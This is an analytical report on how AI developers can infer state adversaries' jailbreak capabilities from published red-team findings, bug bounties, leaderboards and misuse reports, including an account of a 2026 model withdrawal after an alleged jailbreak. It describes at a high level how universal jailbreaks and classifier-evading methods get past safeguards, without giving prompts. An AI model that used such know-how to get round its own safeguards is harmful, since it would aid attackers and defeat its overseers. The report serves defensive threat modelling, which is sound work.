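# Estimating what state adversaries can do from published AI jailbreaks and red-team results

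## The question and the background it needs

Companies that build advanced AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and add other systems to catch what the training misses. People keep finding ways around these protections, and many publish what they find. An intelligence service that finds one has good reason to keep it secret. An AI company deciding how strong its protections must be therefore has to use what researchers, hobbyists and reporters make public to judge what an intelligence service with more people and money may already know.

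Software makers have long had to guess which undisclosed flaws in their products governments know about, and intelligence agencies have had to assess weapons programmes they could not see. Records of both efforts help with the newer question of what state adversaries can do to AI models.

### Models, jailbreaks and safeguards

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI models of its time. Examples from 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

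A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The attacker typically wraps a forbidden request in additional text, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jailbreaks vary greatly in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which elicit only answers that the company blocks out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which elicit some specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. In June 2026, an alleged narrow jailbreak was enough to get Claude Fable 5 withdrawn for almost three weeks.

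Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same text works on many requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks models professionally, describes it in *State of Jailbreaks* as a reusable method for getting a user through a harmful process that needs many exchanges with the model. Davies's definition matters most for states, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project takes hundreds of answers and a jailbreak that yields only one of them is of little use.

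*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the hazard (the kind of harm, such as violent crime), the attack (the technique that draws it out of the model) and the risk (how likely the harmful outcome is and how bad it would be). A published jailbreak is evidence about attacks, and even one that works is not in itself a harm. To estimate the risk, a company also needs to know the uplift, which is what an actor can do with the model beyond what the same actor could do without it. An intelligence service that already employs expert hackers may gain little from answers that would greatly help a beginner.

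Safeguards come in layers. Anthropic lists four for Fable 5:

- Safety training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, scan requests and answers during the conversation and block the dangerous ones.
- Access controls limit who can use a model, or its riskier abilities, at all.
- Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and for this purpose Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days.

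The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that a large group of experts writes for governments, found in its 2025 update that developers are adopting this layered approach, known as defence in depth, so that the failure of one safeguard does less damage. The layers also make published attacks harder to interpret. A tester who gets one harmful answer from a model has beaten its training and the classifiers, but an intelligence officer who needs a hundred such answers must also keep the account from being closed.

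Few people in the field expect any model to resist jailbreaks indefinitely. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* conceded that perfect resistance does not appear possible today, and described the company's aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. Davies reported that the institute's team had broken every model it had tried. Since a state could probably jailbreak a frontier model given enough effort, the useful things to estimate are how broad its jailbreaks are, how many it has, what they cost to find, and how long they work before the company notices.

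This report uses several terms from computer security. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 before its launch. A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. A zero-day is a software flaw for which the maker has released no fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. A jailbreak that Anthropic has never seen is similar to a zero-day, but Anthropic considers software flaws generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

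A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, by what means and with what resources, and which attacks a defence must stop. Companies use their estimate of what states can do to write it. A company that thinks states are far ahead of the public will write a different threat model, and spend its money differently, from one that thinks they are barely ahead.

### Who publishes findings

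Public knowledge of jailbreaks comes from six kinds of source, which differ in what they look for and in how much they tell.

Academics run large, systematic tests. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of jailbreak technique on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 different harmful requests. Government evaluators, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and their safeguards, often before release, and some of their results appear in papers or in the companies' own documents. Paid testers, from specialist organisations such as the non-profit FAR.AI to individual bounty hunters, attack models under an agreement with the developer. Hobbyists break models for fun or reputation and post the results on social media. Journalists report findings that would otherwise have stayed private. In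 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a newspaper account of security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

The companies publish results of their own tests and records of misuse they have caught. The test results appear in documents such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a chapter on jailbreak evaluations. Among the misuse reports, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other makers' tools. These reports offer the closest public view of state operators at work, but they are selective. Anthropic describes its cases as the most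 notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

The sources often disagree. Davies remarked that social media makes models look very easy to break, while company papers make them look perhaps very hard to break. Much of this disagreement comes from people testing different things. On one model, the institute's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects, because the developer had put its effort into the biological safeguards. So a hobbyist's screenshot of a rude answer and a company's claim of strong biological safeguards can both be accurate.

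In August 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak the testers tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 fell to numerous universal ones. In the same month, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) They themselves found universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. A model can evidently withstand the known techniques and still be vulnerable to others, and a state's private techniques are by definition not among the known ones.

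The public record is also incomplete because researchers and companies withhold details, apart from anything states keep secret. The public version of the *AI Security Leaderboard* leaves out operational details of successful jailbreaks, which governments, developers and established researchers can get on request. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything the finder submits. It is unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Reports sent to developers may also go unread. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the developer of Grok in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

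### What "well-resourced" means

Phrases such as "a well-resourced state" are too vague to base an estimate on. The usual alternative is a scale of five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which RAND drew up in 2024 in consultation with security experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale. Each level describes the most that an operation of that class can do.

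| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Large criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
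| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

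RAND cites an allegation that North Korea puts $400 million to $800 million of its military budget into cyber operations, so a single operation at the top level, OC5, could cost more than that country's entire cyber effort in a year. Public red-teaming is tiny by comparison. CNAS cites as a milestone a January 2026 Anthropic test in which testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours, about one person's working year. An OC4 operation has a hundred person-years of labor and an OC5 operation has thousands, though many of the people would be doing something other than jailbreaking.

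The levels grade operations, not countries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that there are only a handful of OC5 operations worldwide. A company that fears a particular state still has to judge whether that state would use an OC5 or an OC4 operation to break its model. OC4 is the better guess for most models, and it lowers the assumed budget from $1 billion to $10 million.

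The scale has weaknesses for this purpose. RAND built it to analyse the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and expressly excluded misuse through a model's ordinary interface, which is where jailbreaks happen. Wiretaps and break-ins are much less useful for jailbreaking a model than for stealing its weights. RAND also warns that a state that already has the tools and staff pays far less for its next attack than the full cost of developing it, so the scale's budgets can mislead. Nor does a large budget show that an attacker is a state. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) starts its state-level tier at $10 million, and its examples include Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose sarin programme cost about $69 million in today's money.

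The defender's side is also vague. RAND pairs each capacity level with a security level that can "likely" thwart most such attackers, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND describes the attacker with numbers but gives no probability for "likely".

The most serious difficulty is that the definition of OC5 assumes what the estimate is meant to measure. Its thousand people have expertise "years ahead" of the public state of the art. An analyst can at least try to check the headcount, time and money, but the lead in expertise is the gap being estimated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out defences against such attackers, takes the phrase from RAND. A company that copies OC5 into its threat model is assuming that states are years ahead, so it cannot then cite OC5 as evidence that they are.

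RAND had grounds for the phrase. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and its report collects cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. But these cases come from conventional espionage and hacking, and even there the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. Jailbreaking chatbots became widespread only after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and the safeguards change with almost every model. States may be well ahead in jailbreaking too. But most of the best people may also work for AI companies and evaluation institutes, and intelligence services may learn a good deal from what they publish.

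### The steps of the estimate

Since nobody can look the gap up, a company has to build its estimate from pieces that it can check:

1. It decides whether a published attack sets a lower bound, meaning a level that the state's knowledge or ability is at least as high as, under stated conditions.
2. It judges how much the single finding shows, given who made it, on which model and against which safeguards.
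3. It extrapolates from the small team behind the finding to a team of the size a state could assign.
4. It turns to the trade in software flaws, where researchers have data on how long zero-days stay secret and how often two parties find the same one.
5. With those data it estimates the hidden stock, that is, the working jailbreaks that someone has found and nobody has published or reported.
6. It looks at past intelligence estimates whose true answers later came out, to learn in which direction such guesses tend to go wrong.
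7. It compares the result with what investigators have caught state operators doing.
8. It revises the threat model, and with it the list of attacks that the safeguards must stop.

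## Deciding whether a published attack sets a lower bound

After someone publishes a working jailbreak, intelligence services usually know at least that much, because they can read the same paper. But this inference depends on several premises, and a company that doesn't check them can credit a state with an ability that it lost months ago or never had.

A lower bound also does not show how much more a state can do. When one jailbreak has been published, a state might know only that one or a thousand others, and a lack of publications does not show that states know nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that the testers had deliberately held some attacks back, so the model may still be breakable.

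### The argument and its premises

The full argument is that a state can do at least what a published attack does, provided that:

1. The finding is true, meaning that the attack really got the model to give help that its safeguards should block.
2. The state can read the attack, or rebuild it from what the finder published.
3. The state can reach a model on which the attack works.
4. The attack still works.
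5. The output serves a purpose that the state has.

A company can conclude that a state knows a technique if the finding is true and the state can read or rebuild it. The company needs all five premises to conclude that the state can also get something useful out of the technique. If each premise is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

**The finding is true.** SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it and obtained useful information on cybersecurity and chemistry. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were all minor and that nobody had found a universal one. Both accounts could be accurate if Pliny obtained answers that Anthropic blocks only out of caution, but a reader of the post cannot tell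 whether that is what happened.

The way to find out whether a published attack sets a lower bound is to reproduce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a reproduced result should change a tester's mind. If the test procedure has a probability ε of reporting a success that is not real, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce such output by 1/ε. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the odds rise twentyfold. For rare harms, a failed attempt barely changes the odds, since a model that can produce the output will usually not do so in any given test. Published attacks can therefore set lower bounds, because one real success shows that the model can produce the output. But Kaur stresses that a measured success rate depends on the model, the procedure and the scoring rule. A reproduction on one model is weak evidence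 about another with different safeguards.

**The state can read or rebuild the attack.** Researchers often withhold the prompts that make an attack work. Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* describes a technique that a team at Icaro Lab in Italy tested on 25 models. The team withheld its prompts because it considered them too dangerous to publish, but it made the general idea public, and one member, Matteo Prandi, said that almost everybody can do it. The team's handwritten prompts succeeded 63% of the time on average, while prompts that an AI model produced from the same idea succeeded 43% of the time. A state without the original prompts could therefore still rebuild much of the attack, but it would be less effective.

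Other techniques are much harder to rebuild. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July, gives a jailbreak no points for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. CNAS similarly distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. If the public learns only that a jailbreak exists, a state learns that a search could succeed, which may help it, but it does not yet know the technique.

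**The state can access the model.** Researchers sometimes have access that a state lacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders. If a partner demonstrates an attack on one of these restricted versions, a company can infer little from it about what a state without that access can do.

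Even when anyone can buy access to a model, whether a jailbreak works can depend on the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom it flags as potentially high risk. A jailbreak that works on a professor's account might fail on one that OpenAI already suspects, and a ban ends the attempt. Still, companies are not very good at identifying their customers. When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models in June, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. A foreign service using false identities could presumably have opened an account. For a model on general sale, a company should assume that states can open accounts, and should ask how long those accounts last.

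**The attack still works.** In a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. A company that used a paper about Sol to estimate what the paper's readers can do with Astra would overestimate it.

**The output serves a purpose.** Researchers at Amazon made the finding that led to the June order. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried on the exploit could produce it, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave a state nothing it could not get elsewhere. Comparison with other models is the right test of uplift, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and in late June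 CNAS considered its severity still contested.

### Knowledge, ability, use and intent

The publication of an attack doesn't show that states are using it, and security analysts have long distinguished between such claims. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization’s Cyber Threat Level?*, describe an adversary by its capability, intent and targeting, and note that many adversaries show a mixture of levels. For jailbreaks, it helps to split capability further into knowing a technique and being able to use it.

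| Claim about the state | What has to be true | Support from a publication | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the technique | The finding is true, and the state can read or rebuild it | Strong | Rarely needed |
| It can use the technique | It also has access to a model on which the attack still works | Moderate, and weaker after a fix | Tests of the attack from an ordinary account |
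| It has used the technique | It also had a reason to, and acted on it | Weak | Account logs and investigations of attacks |
| It intends to use the technique | Its leaders or officers have decided to | None | Intelligence about its plans |

Knowing a technique does not make someone good at using it. Anthropic's severity scale has a separate score for the effort of turning a jailbreak into a working attack, assuming the attacker already knows the technique. That score covers skill with language models, while hacking skill is considered under capability gain. A state service with excellent hackers could therefore be clumsy with a jailbreak, at least at first.

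Evidence that an attack has been used has to come from outside the paper that describes it. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentioned that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Nobody could have learned that from the jailbreak literature, and an attacker who runs open-source agents may not need to jailbreak a commercial model.

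A paper can be weak evidence that states use an attack without being evidence that any state intends to, because the person who wrote it was pursuing a researcher's aims and not a state's. Publication makes the attack easier for states that already want to carry one out, which slightly raises the chance of use but doesn't show which states want to.

### What changes after publication

If a state follows the literature, it knows every technique that researchers have published in enough detail to rebuild, and possibly many more. Nobody can recall a paper that others have copied, so this lower bound on the state's knowledge never falls. The state's ability can still shrink whenever a company fixes a weakness, bans an account or withdraws a model, because it can only use the techniques that work on some model it can reach.

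The June episode shows that states can learn about an attack and lose the ability to use it on the same day. On June 12, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* summarised the alleged jailbreak in one sentence, giving any foreign service the gist, and announced that nobody could use the model any more. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, it had a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. States had therefore learned about the technique but lost nearly all ability to use it on Fable 5. Their ability to find the software flaws involved hardly changed, because other models could already find them.

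Fixing an attack rarely ends the technique behind it, because someone who understands why the attack worked can look for a variant the company doesn't know of. Security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, although OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. A state that has studied the old jailbreak probably has an advantage in finding the next one. After a fix, a company should therefore lower its estimate of the state's ability, but not to zero.

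Adversaries can also become more capable without any new publication. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that refused every harmful request testers put to it directly. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of the test requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Anyone who had saved the post therefore had a working attack on V4-Pro as soon as it came out. DeepSeek cannot fix the copies that users have already downloaded.

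How much a patch matters thus depends on whether the state needs a particular model. FAR.AI's cost estimates for a universal jailbreak ranged from $58, for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, to more than $14,000 for the best-protected models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. A patch to Fable 5 therefore makes little difference if any frontier model would do, because the state can use the least protected one within reach. But if the state needs the most capable model, patches to that model matter a great deal.

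A jailbreak also becomes less useful over time, even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been very serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Whether a large team could have found it earlier

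The argument so far assumes only that the state can read published attacks. Companies are often tempted to go further and infer that if a small team found a jailbreak, a large state team could have found it earlier. This inference would also cover unpublished attacks, because it assumes the state can make its own discoveries. However, it requires additional assumptions about the state's talent, priorities and access.

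A large team is a poor substitute for a skilled one. FAR.AI's headline costs are for a low-effort attacker, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that on some models, jailbreaking expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by an order of magnitude. A hundred intelligence officers without that expertise might well find fewer jailbreaks than five researchers who have it. Regardless of how team size affects the rate of discovery, a company first has to assume that the state's people are good at jailbreaking.

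The inference also assumes that the state looked for the same attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for concentrating on the model alone and ignoring easier ways to reach the same goal. A researcher may spend months on a difficult jailbreak because it would make a good paper. An intelligence service trying to break into a ministry's network would have no reason to spend that time if stolen passwords or an unguarded model were enough, so the published jailbreak might be one that no state ever tried to find.

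Fable 5 came out on June 9, and by June 12 the US government had heard of the jailbreak Amazon found. A state had at most three days to find it first, unless it had stolen the model or already knew a technique that carried over from an older one. Public testers also often have a head start. Davies described working with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers to find, report and fix attacks, cooperation that foreign services do not get.

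The stronger inference is therefore most plausible for general techniques that work across many models and could have been discovered years ago, and much less plausible for a jailbreak that depends on the details of a newly released model.

### Objections

Secrecy can slow an intelligence service's research. Officers who can discuss their work only with a few cleared colleagues miss the criticism and chance suggestions that help open researchers, and two teams in the same service might not know that they are working on the same problem. There is therefore good reason to doubt that states always discover things first, though they have at times led the public by years in other kinds of espionage. But a secret service can read public papers as easily as anyone else, so its secrecy doesn't weaken the argument that states can learn from published attacks. Secrecy also hampers defenders, and Gekker,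 Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies.

States may also not be looking for jailbreaks. A Chinese service, for example, might prefer a domestic model. According to Axios, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on a test of building working exploits, so the American models still had an advantage there. Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability on its own scale. Such a model gives states more reason to look for jailbreaks. We still shouldn't infer that states use a jailbreak because it has been published. But a state that ignores jailbreaks today could start using the published ones at any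 time, so the company should plan for a state that has read the literature.

The strongest objection is that public and company researchers may be the best in the world, because the field is so young. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one standard AI chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If these researchers are ahead, we can't infer that large state teams can do at least what small teams have done. But the argument that states can read published attacks becomes more useful, because the published record would be close to everything states know.

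Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, provide some evidence on the other side. They write that AI companies face threats from nation-states that no single company can address alone. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, calibrated to real adversaries, second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, which suggests they did not think existing red teams matched such adversaries. However, they were considering the security of AI systems as a whole, including theft and sabotage, and the paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells red-teaming. Public researchers could still be ahead on jailbreaks in particular.

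### A checklist and an example

A company can put a new finding through these questions:

1. Has anyone reproduced the attack, and on which version of the model?
2. Could a competent engineer rebuild it from the public material alone?
3. Could a state open an account that reaches the model, and how long would the account last?
4. Does the attack or a close variant still work, and on which other models?
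5. What does the output add to what the state can get from its own staff and from unguarded models?
6. Does the evidence support a claim about knowledge, ability, use or intent?
7. From what date does the claim hold, and what would end it?
8. Does any step assume that the state discovered the attack by itself? If so, what does it assume about talent, priorities and access?

Suppose a university group publishes a paper on March 1 about a jailbreak for a company's newest model. The paper reports success on 80% of harmful cyber requests and explains the technique, but leaves out the prompts. The company asks the group for the prompts and reproduces the result the next day.

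It then gives the public paper to two engineers who have not seen the prompts. By March 4 they have a version that works on 60% of the requests. FAR.AI would not call that universal, because its standard requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, but the version is still useful. The company should base its lower bound on the 60% version, since a reader of the paper could build it. The engineers work from an ordinary paid account, which the company's monitoring closes after two days. A state could do the same, but would need a supply of new accounts.

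On March 15 the company installs a fix that blocks the rebuilt attack in 98% of attempts. The engineers spend another week looking for variants and find none, which makes it less likely that a state has one but does not rule it out. The attack still works on an older, unpatched model, but the answers it gets there are no better than those of a free open-weight model. On the newest model, the jailbreak had produced exploits that no open-weight model could match.

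The company should assume that any state service that follows the field has known the technique since March 4 at the latest. Between March 4 and March 15, such a service could have used it on the newest model to get help unavailable elsewhere, for as long as its accounts lasted. Since then, the company has evidence only of a small remaining ability on that model, and of an ability on the older one that adds nothing beyond what is available elsewhere. The company would need to check its account logs for evidence that anyone used the jailbreak during those eleven days. The paper doesn't show that any state knew the technique before March 1, and it gives the company no reason to change its view of any state's intentions. The company should reopen its entry on the attack if someone publishes a variant, or if it releases a new model on which the old attack works again.

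## Judging what one published finding shows

A published attack can set a lower bound and still reveal little about what an attacker could achieve with it. The jailbreak may have worked once in a hundred attempts, or produced instructions that fail in practice, or yielded something that free tools also provide. Five questions help a company decide how much weight a report deserves:

1. Which model did the finder attack, and which safeguards were active?
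2. How many attempts did the finder make?
3. Was the output correct and useful?
4. Could weaker tools have produced the same output?
5. Who gains if people believe the claim?

### The model and the number of attempts

A result on one model is a poor guide to another, as the wide range of costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows. Resistance also changes quickly. Davies reported in December 2025 that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a company can't assume that the most capable model is the best protected.

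The number of attempts matters because even a well-protected model fails occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. For help with chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 50% after about 50 attempts on Astra and about 12 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again, and each failure gives the company another opportunity to notice the account. Even so, a low success rate per attempt is less reassuring than it looks, and a screenshot of one success means little without the number of failed attempts.

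Failed attempts are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in the January 2026 test in which they found no universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. A month later the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, the institute also built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. (Anthropic still maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it apparently did not count this one.) The 198,000 failures were good evidence about the methods testers had in January, but much weaker evidence about what a team with a new method could do.

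### Whether the output is correct

Many jailbreak tests count a success whenever the model doesn't refuse and its answer looks like what the attacker wanted. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether such answers would work in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their software splits an answer into steps, looks up each step on the web, works out how the steps depend on each other, and rates how usable the whole procedure is. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers that earlier scoring had counted as successes. If the same error rates applied to a paper reporting 80% success, the true figure would be between 39% and 62%.

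Models sometimes respond to a harmful request with deliberately false information that looks harmful, instead of refusing. Wu and colleagues collected 154 such answers. Five existing scoring methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. The new software still accepted 42%, although the team did not separately verify that every answer was false. Because the software relies on web searches, it may also reject correct steps that nobody has published, and a state service would value unpublished help most.

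False answers hinder a beginner more than a state, because a state with chemists or exploit developers can throw out the bad answers, while a beginner may be unable to tell which ones are bad. A company should therefore discount a reported success rate heavily when estimating what amateurs can do, and less for states.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can also make a model worse at the task, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise companies against counting this loss as an extra layer of protection. The team, working at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning, most of them in biology. The jailbreaks came from bug bounty submissions, government testers and academic papers, and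 experienced red-teamers had developed most of them against deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, or 20.4 percentage points. The strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Weaker models lost more partly because they often failed to understand the more complicated jailbreaks, so they never reached the question. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark.

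The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on the benchmark that requires the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that requires the most. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because there are only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, in which the model works through many steps by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost an average of 40% of its performance when tested with a subset of the jailbreaks.

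Averages over 28 jailbreaks understate how much of a model's performance a capable attacker would preserve. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on the three models that had them, and versions that evaded the classifiers better did not give worse answers. A state would presumably use its best jailbreak, so a company should assume that a strong model answers questions about as well when jailbroken as it does normally. The performance loss could be substantial in long hacking operations, but the evidence is a preliminary result on one task, which is too little to rely on for defence.

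These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Zhu and colleagues compared the same model with and without a jailbreak, on questions that were only a proxy for harmful ones. A model that deliberately gives false answers to a request for a weapon might not do so on a biology test. Most of the benchmarks Wu and colleagues used also date from 2024, when models were weaker and more of the wrong answers may have come from a lack of ability.

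### A paper, a post and a press investigation

The study by Zhu and colleagues does well on the five questions. It names the models and says which had classifiers, scores the answers against a key, and compares jailbroken models with weaker unjailbroken ones. Zhu and colleagues work for the company whose models they attacked, and their conclusion is more credible because it is awkward for that company. The study is weakest on usefulness, because picking the right option in a test is easier than writing a procedure that works in a laboratory.

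Readers usually learn less from a hobbyist's post. When Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, readers learned which model had been jailbroken, but they could not judge whether its answers were correct or whether a weaker model would have given them too. Hobbyists gain followers from dramatic claims, so a company should give little weight to a post whose result it cannot reproduce. Hobbyists may also post publicly because they have no better outlet, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that third parties often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. A post that includes the working prompt can be better evidence than a paper that withholds it, because anyone can test the prompt. The old post that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro on every test request included its prompt.

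In October 2025, NBC News tested several OpenAI models. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, complied with 243 of 250 harmful queries (97.2%). A "mini" model that handles some users' requests failed 49% of the time. With 250 queries, the statistical uncertainty on the first figure is a few percentage points. But a compliance rate does not measure whether the instructions would have worked, and newsrooms, like hobbyists, benefit from publishing alarming numbers.

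The more dramatic figure is less useful for estimating what a state can do. A state can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing, so a jailbreak for such a model gives the state almost no new capability. The 49% figure is more informative because a state cannot alter a model it reaches only through a company's service. A company would still need to know what that smaller model can do that the open ones can't.

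### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, the US government acted on a single jailbreak report within a day. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening to share its researchers' findings, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

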